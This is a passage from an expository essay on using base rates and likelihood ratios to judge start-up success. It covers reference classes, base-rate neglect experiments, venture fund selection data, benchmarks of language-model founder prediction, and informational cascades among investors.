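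Narrowing the class also leaves fewer ventures from which to estimate the success rate. If the class is further limited to ventures founded by two former nurses, it may contain only this company, and its success rate is unknown until the company has succeeded or failed. The estimate becomes unreliable well before the class is that small. If 2 of 20 similar ventures succeeded, the observed rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With 200 successes in 2,000 ventures, it runs from about 9% to 11%.

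Statisticians often compromise by pulling the narrow class's rate towards that of a broader one:

estimate = (successes in narrow class + k × broad rate) / (size of narrow class + k)

Here k is the weight given to the broad rate, measured in ventures. If 2 of 20 ventures in the narrow class succeeded, the broad rate is 2% and k = 50, the estimate is 3/70, or 4.3%. As the narrow class grows, its own record gets more weight. Choosing k requires a judgement about how much the true success rates of such classes differ, and someone with records for many narrow classes can estimate k from them.

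Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that Reichenbach's problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines it as frequency. If probability is a ratio of equally possible cases, someone has to choose the set of cases. If it is a logical relation, it depends on which evidence one includes. If it is a physical tendency, it depends on which features of the set-up produce it. A subjectivist who allows any consistent set of opinions avoids the problem but can't advise an investor who wants to know what to believe. A subjectivist who adds that opinions should follow known frequencies must say which frequencies.

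Hájek responds by treating conditional probability as basic. The investor then doesn't have to ask whether 24% or 47% is the company's real probability, because each is conditional on something different. She still has to decide which probability to use. Since she is required to use all her evidence, she must condition on both the region and the referral, and she has to estimate that figure without a published table.

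### Counting the funding twice

The companies used to calculate a base rate may all share the signal that an investor plans to adjust for. 80,000 Hours reports figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward on 22,004 companies that received venture capital between 1987 and 2008. Of these, 9% had listed on a stock exchange, 26% had been acquired, 34% had shut down or gone more than five years without funding, and the rest had no known outcome. An investor who starts from the 9% and then raises it because a company has venture capital has counted the same fact twice.

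The error can be enormous. Suppose that 100,000 start-ups seek venture capital and 1,000 get it. Of the funded ones, 90 go public, in line with the 9%, and so do 10 of the others (an invented number). The base rate for all 100,000 is then 0.1%. Of the start-ups that go public, 90% were funded, compared with 910 of the 99,900 that don't, or 0.91%, so the likelihood ratio for funding is about 99. Applying that ratio to 0.1% gives the correct 9%, while applying it to 9%, which already accounts for funding, gives 91%.

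Every success and every failure in the funded population has funding, so within that population the likelihood ratio for being funded is exactly 1. Similarly, VCBench's 1.9% base rate describes start-ups that had already raised more than $100,000, so learning that one of them raised a first $300,000 should not change it. A later Series A is new evidence, but its likelihood ratio has to be measured among start-ups that had already raised more than $100,000. A ratio measured across everyone who wanted to start a company would partly count the early funding twice.

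### Do people ignore base rates?

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment on this question in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told one group that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

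The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, a much smaller difference than there should have been. Someone who says 50% when 30% of the men are engineers is treating the description as having a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 2.3. The same description should take someone who starts from 70% to about 84%. People knew how to use the proportions, because without any description they answered 30% and 70%. But when they read about a man of high ability whom his colleagues liked, the median answer in both groups was 50%, so they ignored the base rate even though the description fit either profession and told them nothing useful.

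Maya Bar-Hillel argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1980) that people neglect base rates because they rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item dominate. A fact seems more relevant when it concerns the particular case or appears to cause the outcome. In a standard problem, 85% of a city's taxis belong to one company and 15% to another, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident came from the smaller company. The probability that the witness is right about this taxi is 41%, but the usual answer is 80%. When Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with another general statistic about the two fleets, more people took the fleets' sizes into account. Tversky and Kahneman got a similar effect by making the base rate causal. In their version, the fleets were the same size, but one company's drivers were responsible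 for 85% of the accidents.

An investor listening to a founder is in much the same position as the people who heard about the witness, because the pitch is about one company and the 1.9% comes from thousands of others. If Bar-Hillel is right, a reason why companies fail might help the investor more than the percentage alone, for example that most companies selling to clinics run out of money while waiting for a contract.

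In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler reviewed the experiments and concluded, against the standard account, that people rarely ignore base rates altogether and that the weight they give them depends on how they encounter the information. People tend to use a base rate more when they learn it from experience or can see for themselves that the sampling is random. The management students and executives in Hoffrage and colleagues' experiment fit his description, since when given percentages they repeated the base rate more often than the detection rate.

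Koehler also questioned whether the answer treated as correct in the laboratory applies outside it. An experimenter supplies one base rate and guarantees it. In ordinary life there may be several, some out of date, and Bayes' theorem does not require a person to use any of them as a prior. The table shows that this is a fair point for start-ups. It justifies uncertainty about the prior within the range that relevant data allow, but not ignoring the data, because no plausible population of young companies has a 50% rate of exits above $500 million.

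### The odds that founders give themselves

For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these owners, 81% put their own business's odds of success at seven out of ten or better, and 33% put them at ten out of ten. Only 39% gave a business like theirs odds of seven out of ten or better. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

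The survey let the founder decide what success means, and how bold seven out of ten is depends on her definition. If she means lasting five years, and she starts from today's American five-year survival rate of 51.6%, she needs private evidence with a modest likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If she means the kind of outcome that VCBench counts as success, she needs a ratio of about 120, and no finite ratio would justify ten out of ten under either definition.

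Most founders can be right to think their odds are better than average. *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, makes this point about such surveys. Suppose that half of all ventures succeed and that an early test gives good news to 80% of founders, whose chance rises to 60%, and bad news to the other 20%, whose chance falls to 10%. Four founders in five are then above average. But the average chance must still equal the overall success rate of 50%. The owners in the survey look too optimistic on this measure, because their answers imply an average of at least two thirds, even if everyone who answered below seven out of ten had said zero. That is well above current five-year survival, though the owners belonged to another generation and some may have had a shorter period in mind. They had also just committed themselves, and people tend to think better of a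 choice once they have made it.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo removed most of these ambiguities by building a small market in a laboratory. Groups of 12 to 16 people decided, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market with room for a stated number of winners. Entrants who ranked within that number shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for four winners, entrants as a group broke even if nine people entered and lost money if more did. Ranks depended on chance in some rounds and on a quiz or a set of puzzles in others.

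More people entered when skill decided the ranks than when chance did, and they earned less. A taste for gambling can't explain this, because it would have drawn them into the chance rounds too. Entry was highest in sessions where people had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would pay, and entrants in those sessions lost money on average. Their forecasts of how many others would enter were reasonable, but many expected the entrants as a group to lose while they themselves made a profit. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect. People who volunteered because they were good at trivia overlooked that everyone else in the room had done the same. The experiment used a quiz with small stakes, so it cannot show how large the effect is among real founders. But a founder who enters a market because she knows it well will find that many of her competitors know it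 well too.

She may still be right to start above the base rate. Suppose the software company in Indiana has signed contracts with three clinics, and no database records these contracts. Suppose also that 30% of ventures that go on to raise $1 million have such contracts at this stage, compared with 10% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a prior of 24% to 49%. To reach 70% from 24%, she would need a ratio of 7.4.

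Most founders of failed companies were also determined and believed in their product, so the likelihood ratio for these traits is close to 1. The 24% is already the success rate of people who thought they had spotted something. Expertise also has a ratio close to 1 in an industry where nearly every founder is an expert. Private knowledge justifies a higher prior when it is less common among the failures in her reference class than among the successes. She can check this by asking founders of failed companies what they had at the same stage. If most of them also had three signed contracts, hers should hardly change the 24% estimate.

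## How much a selection decision reveals

A low admission rate alone does not show that a programme chooses well, because a lottery can also admit only 1% of its applicants. If 200 of 10,000 ventures will succeed, a lottery that admits 1% of them takes about 2 successes and 98 failures. It admits both groups at the same rate, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and an admitted venture still has a 2% chance of success.

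A low acceptance rate makes a strong signal possible. No programme can admit more successes than there are, so if p is the prior probability of success and a is the acceptance rate, the probability of success after admission is at most p/a. With a prior of 2%, a programme that admits 10% of ventures cannot raise the probability above 20%, even if it admits every venture that will succeed. A programme that admits 1% could raise it to 100% if it chose only successes, or leave it at 2% if it chose by lottery.

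Finding where a real selector falls in that range requires knowing what happened to the ventures it rejected. Investors rarely track those companies, but Jang and Kaplan could because the Chicago fund they studied gave them its whole list.

### One fund's decisions

The fund had 8,815 deals on its list, analysed 366 in depth and invested in 114. Its acceptance rate fell from 9.2% in 2015 to 0.4% in 2019, mainly because the list grew from 153 deals in the last months of 2015 to 1,318 in 2019. The number of investments also fell, from 14 to 5. In 2020 one online conference added more than 1,000 deals to the list. Meeting more companies at a conference lowers a fund's acceptance rate but doesn't make the fund better at choosing among them.

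The fund was small. It started with $1 million, and its first cheques to these companies averaged $110,000. It described itself as passive, meaning that it rarely led a round or took a board seat. For each of the 366 companies it worked out four scores, adding up smaller ones and capping the total at 10:

- Team covered the founders' skills, experience and passion, and the company's advisers.
- Market covered size, growth and competition.
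- Product covered quality, value to customers, how hard it would be to copy, and how customers had responded.
- Exit covered the existing investors' ability to pay for further rounds, partnerships, and the chance of a sale.

The companies that received money had higher averages on all four scores than the companies that the fund scored and then declined. The gap was about one point on team and on product, and smaller on the other two. (The team score turned out not to predict which companies would raise large sums.)

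Jang and Kaplan's fairest comparison leaves out companies the fund rejected for being outside the Midwest, since the fund might otherwise have liked them. Success here means raising at least $10 million of venture capital by March 2024. The success counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the group sizes.

| Fund's decision | Companies | Share that succeeded | Successes | Likelihood ratio |
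|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 5,041 | 7% | about 353 | 0.9 |
| Scored but not funded | 244 | 15% | about 37 | 2.1 |
| Funded | 114 | 32% | about 37 | 5.5 |
| All | 5,399 | 7.9% | about 427 | |

The base rate is therefore close to 8%. The fund had picked 37 of the 427 successes, or about 9%, and 77 of the 4,972 failures, or about 1.5%. Dividing the unrounded shares gives a likelihood ratio of 5.6. If the rounded 32% stands for 36 companies instead of 37, the ratio is 5.4, so 5.5 is a reasonable estimate to use from here on. It happens to be close to the invented programme's ratio of 5.

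Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding does. With only 114 funded companies, a 95% confidence interval for the 32% runs from about 24% to 41%, which puts the likelihood ratio between about 3.7 and 8. Even the low end is well above 1, so the fund clearly did better than random selection. Still, two thirds of the companies it chose had not raised $10 million, and it had passed over nine in ten of the successes. The share of successes it missed is a poor measure of its judgement, because a fund with money for 114 investments could not have backed all 427 successes.

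### What the ratio depends on

The likelihood ratio for the same decisions changes with the definition of success. If success means raising $1 million, 24% of unscored companies succeeded, compared with 61% of those scored but not funded and 88% of those funded. The base rate is then 27% and the likelihood ratio is about 19. That ratio is partly circular because the fund's own cheque counts towards the $1 million, although a typical cheque covered only a tenth of it. If success means raising $25 million, which 13% of the funded companies did, the ratio is about 4. Only about five funded companies raised $50 million, too few to estimate a ratio.

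Jang and Kaplan used the fund's own results at the end of 2022 to check whether companies that raised more money also made more for investors. Of 26 investments that had raised at least $10 million, 13 were worth more than three times what the fund had paid, compared with 6 of the 63 that had raised less. The $10 million threshold is therefore a reasonable stand-in for success, but it misclassifies some companies badly. One company that counts as a failure in the table, having raised less than $1 million, sold for almost 70 times the fund's investment.

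Companies missing from PitchBook count as having raised nothing, and the fund never scored most of them, so if some did raise money, the table exaggerates the gap between the groups. If PitchBook had missed 50 unscored companies that each raised $10 million, which would be a lot to miss for rounds of that size, the base rate would rise to 8.8% and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 5. The error could be larger at the $1 million threshold, since small rounds are easier to miss.

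The likelihood ratio also depends on which companies applied. If another 5,000 hopeless ventures had applied and the fund had rejected them all, the base rate would drop to 4.1%, the acceptance rate would halve, and the likelihood ratio would double to about 11. A funded company's chance of success would still be 32%, because the fund would have backed the same 114 companies. A selector can therefore get a high ratio by attracting weak applicants. An investor who uses someone else's ratio has to apply it to the base rate of the population it was measured in, or have a reason to think it holds for a different one.

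It is hard to tell from one fund how far its figures apply to others. The fund's list included 34% of the Midwestern start-ups that raised seed money in the period, and those companies did not differ significantly in total funding, survival or failure from the ones it missed. That is decent evidence that the list was typical of the region, but not that the fund's skill at choosing was typical. Jang and Kaplan disclose that Kaplan invests in start-ups and venture capital funds, though not in this one. The ratio measures only how closely funding and later success go together, regardless of whether the fund's money contributed to that success.

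### What rejection means

Acceptance and rejection are two possible results of one decision, so the probability after rejection follows from figures already in hand. Let q be the posterior after acceptance. Every success is either among the accepted ventures or among the rejected ones, which gives

p = a × q + (1 − a) × P(success | rejected)

and therefore

P(success | rejected) = (p − aq) / (1 − a)

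For the Chicago fund p is 7.9%, a is 114/5,399 or 2.1%, and q is 32%:

(0.079 − 0.021 × 0.32) / (1 − 0.021) = 0.074

Rejection lowers the probability of success from 7.9% to 7.4%, which matches the 390 successes among the 5,285 companies without the fund's money. Acceptance raises the probability by 24 percentage points, 46 times as much as rejection lowers it, because the fund rejected 46 companies for each one it accepted.

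A founder is therefore nearly right to ignore a rejection from a very selective investor, but she would be wrong to ignore one from an investor that accepts half of its applicants. In the earlier example, where half of 1,000 seed-funded ventures raised a Series A, failing to raise one lowered a venture's chance of success from 3% to 1%.

In the formula, a should be the probability that this particular venture gets in, given what the person using the formula knows. Suppose a founder with good private evidence puts her chance of success at 20%, her chance of acceptance at 30%, and her chance of success if accepted at 40%. A rejection should lower her estimate of success to (0.20 − 0.12)/0.70, or 11.4%, even if the programme rejects 98% of applicants. The rejection is worse news for her than for most applicants because she had more reason to expect acceptance.

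The stage at which the fund refuses a company also matters. The fund turned down 5,041 Midwestern companies without scoring them, and 7% of those succeeded. It turned down another 244 after scoring them in a close analysis, and 15% of those succeeded. Being scored and then refused has a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a founder should be more confident after such a refusal than she was before the fund had heard of her, but less confident than she was just before the final answer, when she knew that the fund was interested and might still say yes.

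The reason for a refusal carries information as well. The fund recorded a main reason for 7,199 of the companies it never scored:

| Main reason | Companies |
|---|---|
| Outside the region | 2,888 |
| Wrong industry | 1,145 |
| Too early | 911 |
| Uninteresting | 719 |
| Competition | 314 |
| Business model | 302 |
| Valuation too high | 195 |
| Market too small | 147 |
| Other, including the team | 578 |

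Companies that the fund refused because of their business model, competition or market, or because it found them uninteresting, were significantly less likely to raise $10 million. Of those it found uninteresting, 61% had failed by March 2024. Companies it refused because their valuation was too high were significantly more likely to raise $10 million, presumably because other investors already thought well of them, so a refusal for this reason is, on average, a good sign for the company.

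A refusal based on location is the clearest example of one that reflects no judgement of the business. Roughly 15% of companies outside the Midwest raised at least $10 million (calculated by subtracting the Midwestern companies from the full sample), about twice the rate of the unscored Midwestern companies. The refusal did not cause that difference, and anyone who already knew where a company was based should have learned almost nothing from the fund's decision to pass.

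All this assumes that a founder learns the true reason. Investors may give a polite one instead, and a founder who suspects this should condition on having been told the reason rather than assume the reason is true, as with the good-news emails described earlier.

### The average posterior equals the prior

The equation for rejection is a case of a general rule. Take any set of possible pieces of news, exactly one of which will arrive. Multiply the posterior after each piece by the probability that it arrives, and add up the results. The total is the prior:

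P(S) = P(E₁) × P(S | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(S | E₂) + …

Each product on the right is the probability of success together with that piece of news, and adding these up recovers all the successes. For the Chicago fund there are three possible results. A Midwestern company has a 93.4% chance of going unscored, a 4.5% chance of a score without an investment, and a 2.1% chance of an investment:

0.934 × 7% + 0.045 × 15% + 0.021 × 32% = 7.9%

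Before a selection decision, no one can expect it to make them more optimistic on average. A founder may hope for a favorable decision and know that it would raise her estimate a great deal, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel. She should already be more confident if she expects to be more confident next week whatever the decision is.

The rule can be used to check whether planned updates are consistent. Suppose an investor gives a company an 8% chance of success, and says she will raise that to 15% if a certain programme admits it and stay at 8% if the programme does not. This plan is inconsistent unless she is sure that the programme will reject the company. If she thinks admission has a 2% chance, rejection should lower her estimate to 7.9%, a correction that hardly matters in practice. If she thinks admission has a 50% chance, rejection should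 lower her estimate to 1%, and staying at 8% would be a serious mistake.

If acceptance into a programme is informative and a venture has a real chance of getting in, rejection must be informative too. People sometimes describe a programme's admissions as proof of quality and its rejections as noise, which is wrong for any such programme. A weaker version of the claim is defensible for a programme that admits 2% of applicants, because its rejections are nearly noise.

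### Y Combinator and leading investors

VCBench counts a start-up as successful if it exits above $500 million or raises more than $500 million. Chen and colleagues report a base rate of 1.9%, which is the success rate an investor would get by backing every start-up in the population (the paper's "market index"). The rate was 3.2% for companies chosen by Y Combinator and 5.6% for those chosen by leading, or "tier-1", venture capital firms.

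Converting these percentages to odds and dividing by the base-rate odds gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for Y Combinator and 3.1 for the leading firms. The unicorn rates from Lenny's Newsletter give a similar ratio for Y Combinator, about 1.8. Admission to Y Combinator is therefore weaker evidence of a very large outcome than its reputation might suggest. But VCBench doesn't report the counts behind the 3.2% or the 5.6%, so we can't tell how much of the 1.7 or the 3.1 is due to chance.

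The small Chicago fund's ratio of 5.5 comes from a long list that included many companies no investor would back, and from a modest threshold of $10 million. At a threshold of $25 million, the ratio fell to about 4. The VCBench population includes only start-ups that had already raised more than $100,000, which excludes many of the easy rejections. The fund's higher ratio therefore doesn't show that it chooses better than the most famous firms in the industry.

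### Moving a predictor to another base rate

Chen and colleagues gave nine language models an anonymised summary of each founder's education, jobs and earlier exits, and asked them to predict success or failure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had the best combination of precision and recall by the paper's main measure. Of its predictions of success, 29.1% were right (its precision), and it identified 16.2% of all successes (its recall).

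GPT-4o's 29.1% precision can't be compared directly with the leading firms' 5.6%, because 9% of the founders in the test were successful, compared with 1.9% in the population the firms chose from. Adding more failures to the test would give the model more chances to flag one by mistake, which would lower its precision even though the model hadn't changed.

The likelihood ratio is the part that might survive the move. In the test, the prior odds of success were 9 to 91, or 0.099. A precision of 29.1% is odds of 0.410. Dividing gives

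0.410 / 0.099 = 4.1

At a base rate of 1.9%, the prior odds are 0.0194. Multiplying by 4.1 gives posterior odds of 0.080, so a founder whom GPT-4o flags would have a 7.4% chance of success in the real population, about a quarter of the raw precision.

The table does the same for four of the other models and adds the probability for founders whom a model does not flag.

| Model | Precision in the test | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Flagged, at 1.9% | Not flagged, at 1.9% |
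|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 14.6 | 22% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 11.7 | 19% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 4.1 | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 2.1 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 1.5 | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The models, like investors, differed in strictness. DeepSeek-V3 flagged very few founders, so a flag from it raised the probability of success a lot, while the absence of one barely changed it. The Gemini models flagged founders freely, and their refusals were more informative than their flags. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is very uncertain because it rests on so few flags. The results for the separate parts of the test imply that it flagged only 42 of the 9,000 founders, of whom 24 were successful.

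Applying the likelihood ratio to a new population assumes that the model would flag the same share of successes and the same share of failures there as in the test. For GPT-4o, those shares are 16.2% and about 3.9%. The assumption holds if the compilers drew both groups at random, even if they took a larger fraction of the successes. The assumption is doubtful here, because VCBench leaves out companies that did fairly well. Those companies count as failures in the real population, but their founders probably resemble successful founders more than the founders of dead companies do. If these companies made up a tenth of all failures and GPT-4o flagged 10% of them, its likelihood ratio would fall to 3.6 and the 7.4% probability of success would fall to 6.5%.

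Chen and colleagues warn that precision does not scale in proportion to the base rate, but their chart comparing models with investors scales the investors' figures that way. To adjust from a base rate of 1.9% to one of 9%, it multiplies the leading firms' 5.6% by 9/1.9 and gets 26.5%. Converting through the odds gives 23%. The chart therefore overstates the investors' precision, and correcting it widens GPT-4o's lead. That lead is still weak evidence that a language model would have outperformed the investors. Chen and colleagues note that investors compete for deals and can choose only among those they find and win, while a model in a test can pick anyone on the list.

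*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) ignores the difference in base rates altogether. It reports that a model built from decision trees, which runs on a laptop in two minutes, reached a precision of 25.1% on VCBench's public data, and calls this roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. That comparison divides 25.1% by the average fund's 1.9% success rate, although 9% of founders in the data were successful. The model's likelihood ratio is 3.4, which at a 1.9% base rate gives a precision of 6.2%, or about 3 times the average fund's rate. That is still respectable for a model that needs so little computation.

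Base rates can also change over time within one population. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) followed 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products and others vote on them. Within 18 months, 1.29% of the launches from 2020 had led to a Series A, compared with 0.50% of those from 2022, after venture funding had shrunk. If a predictor with a likelihood ratio of 4 had flagged a launch, the probability of a Series A would have been 5% in 2020 but 2% in 2022, so anyone still using the 2020 figure in 2022 would have been badly overconfident.

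### Newer models and hindsight

Later entrants have done better than the nine models in the original test. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, reports that the leading entry in April 2026 was a language model trained with rewards for correct predictions. It scored 36.6% on the benchmark's main measure, which combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight, compared with 25.1% for GPT-4o. The combined score cannot be converted into a likelihood ratio, because many pairs of precision and recall produce the same score.

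Ihlamur's own model does allow the calculation. It used 28 facts about each founder's career and no language model. In a test on 4,500 founders whose outcomes the organisers had kept private, it flagged 73 of the 405 successes and 151 of the 4,095 failures. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.9, which raises the probability of success from a base rate of 1.9% to 8.6%. Much of the model's predictive power came from whether the founder had already sold a company or taken one public. About 84% of the successful founders had not, and in more than 120 experiments Ihlamur found almost nothing that distinguished them from the founders who failed. He concludes that career histories contain limited information, and that better predictions will need facts about the idea, the market or the rest of the team.

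Some reported likelihood ratios are much higher, and they deserve suspicion. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports precision about ten times the base rate of around 8%. In the first of its three test groups, precision was 82%, which implies a likelihood ratio above 50. The same system predicted the total amount each company would raise with an average error below 4%. No one can forecast a young company's funding that closely from what is known at the start. It is far more likely that some of the public information about the founders and companies dated from after the money had arrived.

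Kumar's six co-authors also worked on VCBench, and all six belong to Vela Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Their commercial interest in prediction is a reason to want outsiders to repeat their results, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

VCBench gives some idea of how much hindsight can raise a model's precision. When Chen and colleagues removed only the founders' names and left in employers, universities and dates, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29.1% to 45.8%, which doubles its likelihood ratio to about 8.5. They suspect that the model identified some of the founders and used training data about how their companies had turned out. The anonymised version greatly reduces this problem. Without web access, a model identified only 1.3% of a sample of 300 successful founders, though another model with web access identified 15%.

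Another way to get an inflated ratio is to try many predictors and report the best. Ihlamur and colleagues compared 144 models on a set of Product Hunt launches that included only 53 Series A rounds. The best model scored 0.126 on average precision, a measure of how near the top of a ranking the successes come. On new data it scored 0.037, less than a third of its first score but still well above the 0.008 or so expected from a random ranking. They also tested three of Google's Gemini models, giving them only numbers such as votes and rankings. Without a description of the product, these models could make little use of any business knowledge from their training. The best scored 0.034, below the 0.044 of a standard statistical regression, and the most capable of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored lowest.

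Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, gave a more recent model, GPT-6 Luna, the actual pitch documents. Two of the paper's four authors work at the British fund that supplied the data. The model scored 142 of the fund's investments that were at least three years old, 43 of which the fund had since written off. When one written-off company and one other were picked at random, the full system scored the other company higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ranking companies by the size of the fund's first cheque, a rough measure of its enthusiasm, put the other company higher 51% of the time.

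Hindsight could account for some or all of the model's advantage. The model could read web pages from any date, and its training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. For companies that had more than doubled in value, it found outside support for 64% of the factual categories it checked, compared with 38% for companies the fund had written off. Both early progress and later success leave evidence on the web, and Tang and Carson say they cannot separate the two.

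Even a clean version of this test would not give the likelihood ratio of the fund's decision to invest. The fund had invested in all 142 companies, so within this group that decision has a ratio of 1. Estimating the ratio among all applicants would also require outcomes for those the fund rejected, which it did not have.

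## Passing several stages in sequence

A venture that joins an accelerator may later win the backing of a well-known fund. Someone who hears both pieces of news can deal with them one at a time, using the posterior after the admission as the prior for the investment. Write A for admission and B for the fund's backing. The share of successes that show both signals is

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S and A)

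and the same holds for failures, with F in place of S. Dividing one line by the other gives the odds form for two signals:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(A | S) / P(A | F) × P(B | S and A) / P(B | F and A)

The last ratio is the likelihood ratio of the fund's backing, and both of its percentages describe only admitted ventures. A ratio measured among all the ventures a fund might have backed can be very different.

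Of the same 10,000 ventures, 200 will succeed. The programme admits 10% of the successes (20) and 2% of the failures (196), a ratio of 5. In this example, the fund backs 40% of all successes and 10% of all failures, a ratio of 4. The table shows two ways the fund's choices could be distributed among the admitted ventures.

| Ventures | Successes backed | Failures backed | Likelihood ratio | Success rate if backed |
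|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 80 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Admitted, signals independent given the outcome | 8 of 20 | about 20 of 196 | 4 | 29% |
| Admitted, signals overlap | 12 of 20 | 78 of 196 | 1.5 | 13% |

In the middle row, the fund is as likely to back an admitted venture as any other venture with the same outcome. The odds of success rise from 1:49 to 5:49 and then to 20:49, which is a probability of 29%. In the bottom row, the fund favours the same ventures as the programme. It backs more of the admitted successes than in the middle row, but also four times as many of the admitted failures, so the probability reaches only 13%. An investor who multiplied the odds by 5 and then by 4 here would get 29%, more than twice the true probability.

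Two signals that are independent given the outcome can still be correlated across all ventures. In the middle row, the fund backs 12.8% of admitted ventures but only 10.6% of all ventures, because successes are more common among the admitted. So a correlation between two signals doesn't prove that they overlap. Looking at failed ventures alone is a better test. If the signals overlap as in the bottom row, the fund backs 40% of the failures that the programme admitted and 9% of the other failures.

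Someone who hears about the fund before the admission starts with a ratio of 4, then multiplies it by the ratio for admission among backed ventures, which is 1.9 in the overlapping case. The product is 7.5 in either order.

A signal can also be worth more after another one. If the fund examined graduates of the programme with unusual suspicion, and backed 8 of the 20 that went on to succeed but only 10 of the 196 that went on to fail, its ratio among them would be about 8. This is possible, but start-up investors tend to look at the same facts and at each other's decisions, which usually makes the later signal worth less.

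### The same facts

An accelerator and a fund both look at the same founders' careers, product demonstration and early customers. If a famous employer on a founder's CV impressed the accelerator, it will probably impress the fund too, whether or not it has much to do with success.

Some evidence suggests that founders' credentials add little information once a venture has been admitted to an accelerator. *Founder Backgrounds and Startup Funding* examined 2,113 Y Combinator companies and found that founders' backgrounds explained less than 4% of the variation in how much the companies raised. Experience at one of five large technology companies was associated with about 22% less funding, but that result changed sign in further checks. The only result that held up was that each extra co-founder was associated with about 21% more funding. The paper also cites earlier work by Ren and colleagues,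 who found that founders' education made more difference to funding outside Y Combinator than inside it.

One would expect this if the programme had already taken credentials into account. An applicant without a famous degree or employer presumably needed some other strength to get in, so credentials distinguish less between those admitted. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had no usable data on degrees and left out companies with no recorded funding, the companies a credential might have helped most.

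### Informational cascades

Investors who watch each other create a different kind of overlap. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this with people who decide one after another, each of whom sees what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on her own information.

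The simplest version of the model, applied to investors, assumes that half of all ventures are good. Each investor forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and the impressions are independent given the venture's quality. An investor puts money in if she thinks the venture is more likely good than bad, and tosses a coin if the chances are even. The names come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

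1. Ann goes first and has only her impression. She invests in 70% of good ventures and 30% of bad ones, so her investment has a likelihood ratio of 2.3.
2. Bob can work out Ann's impression from what she did. If she invested and his own impression is good, he invests. If his is bad, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. After an investment by Ann, he therefore invests in 85% of good ventures and 65% of bad ones, a ratio of 1.3.
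3. Carol sees two investments. Multiplying the unrounded ratios gives odds of about 3 to 1 that the venture is good. A bad impression of her own would lower them to 1.3 to 1, still better than even, so she invests whatever she thinks. Her investment has a ratio of 1.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have invested in any case, and learns nothing from her. He is exactly where she was, so he invests too, and so does everyone after him.

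If Ann and Bob both refuse, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way. If one invests and the other refuses, their impressions must have been opposite, so Carol is in the same position Ann was in.

Suppose a founder shows a newcomer a list of ten such investors who all invested. If the newcomer counts each as an independent signal with a ratio of 2.3, they get odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are about 3 to 1, the same as after Bob.

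Cascades start fast and are often wrong. With these numbers, the chance that one has begun is 79% after two investors and almost 100% after ten. About a quarter of good ventures end up being refused by everyone. The crowd is right 75% of the time, hardly better than Ann's 70% on her own, even though the investors together have plenty of information. If each investor could see the earlier investors' impressions as well as their decisions, later investors would almost always be right.

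The agreement is also fragile because it rests on two people's impressions, however many investors have joined since. Suppose a customer complains publicly, and complaints are twice as common among bad ventures as among good ones. The complaint is weaker evidence than one investor's private impression, but it still lowers the odds from 3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The next investor would then refuse if her own impression were bad, so her decision is informative again, even if a hundred people invested before her. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when impressions are right 75% of the time, an average of ten public pieces of news per thousand decisions raises the chance of settling on the correct choice from 81% to 98%.

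One of their examples is a paper that two journals have already rejected. A third referee who knows this will lean towards rejecting it, and since a single acceptance ends the process, only a cascade of rejections can occur. Founders who have been trying to raise money for six months face a similar problem. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes similar behaviour outside publishing. Patients refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them, and in field experiments employers treated a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant.

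None of these people were investing in start-ups, and start-up investing departs from the model in several ways. Investors talk to one another and sometimes share their reasons. A company that returns for money two years later has new revenue figures, the kind of public news that breaks a cascade, and its share price will have changed too. Founders are also more likely to mention the investors who said yes than those who said no. A ratio of exactly 1 for every late investor is therefore an extreme case. The fall from 2.3 to 1.3 between Ann and Bob seems safer to expect, and it means that the first investor to commit is often the most informative name on a list of backers.

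### A stage that every success must pass

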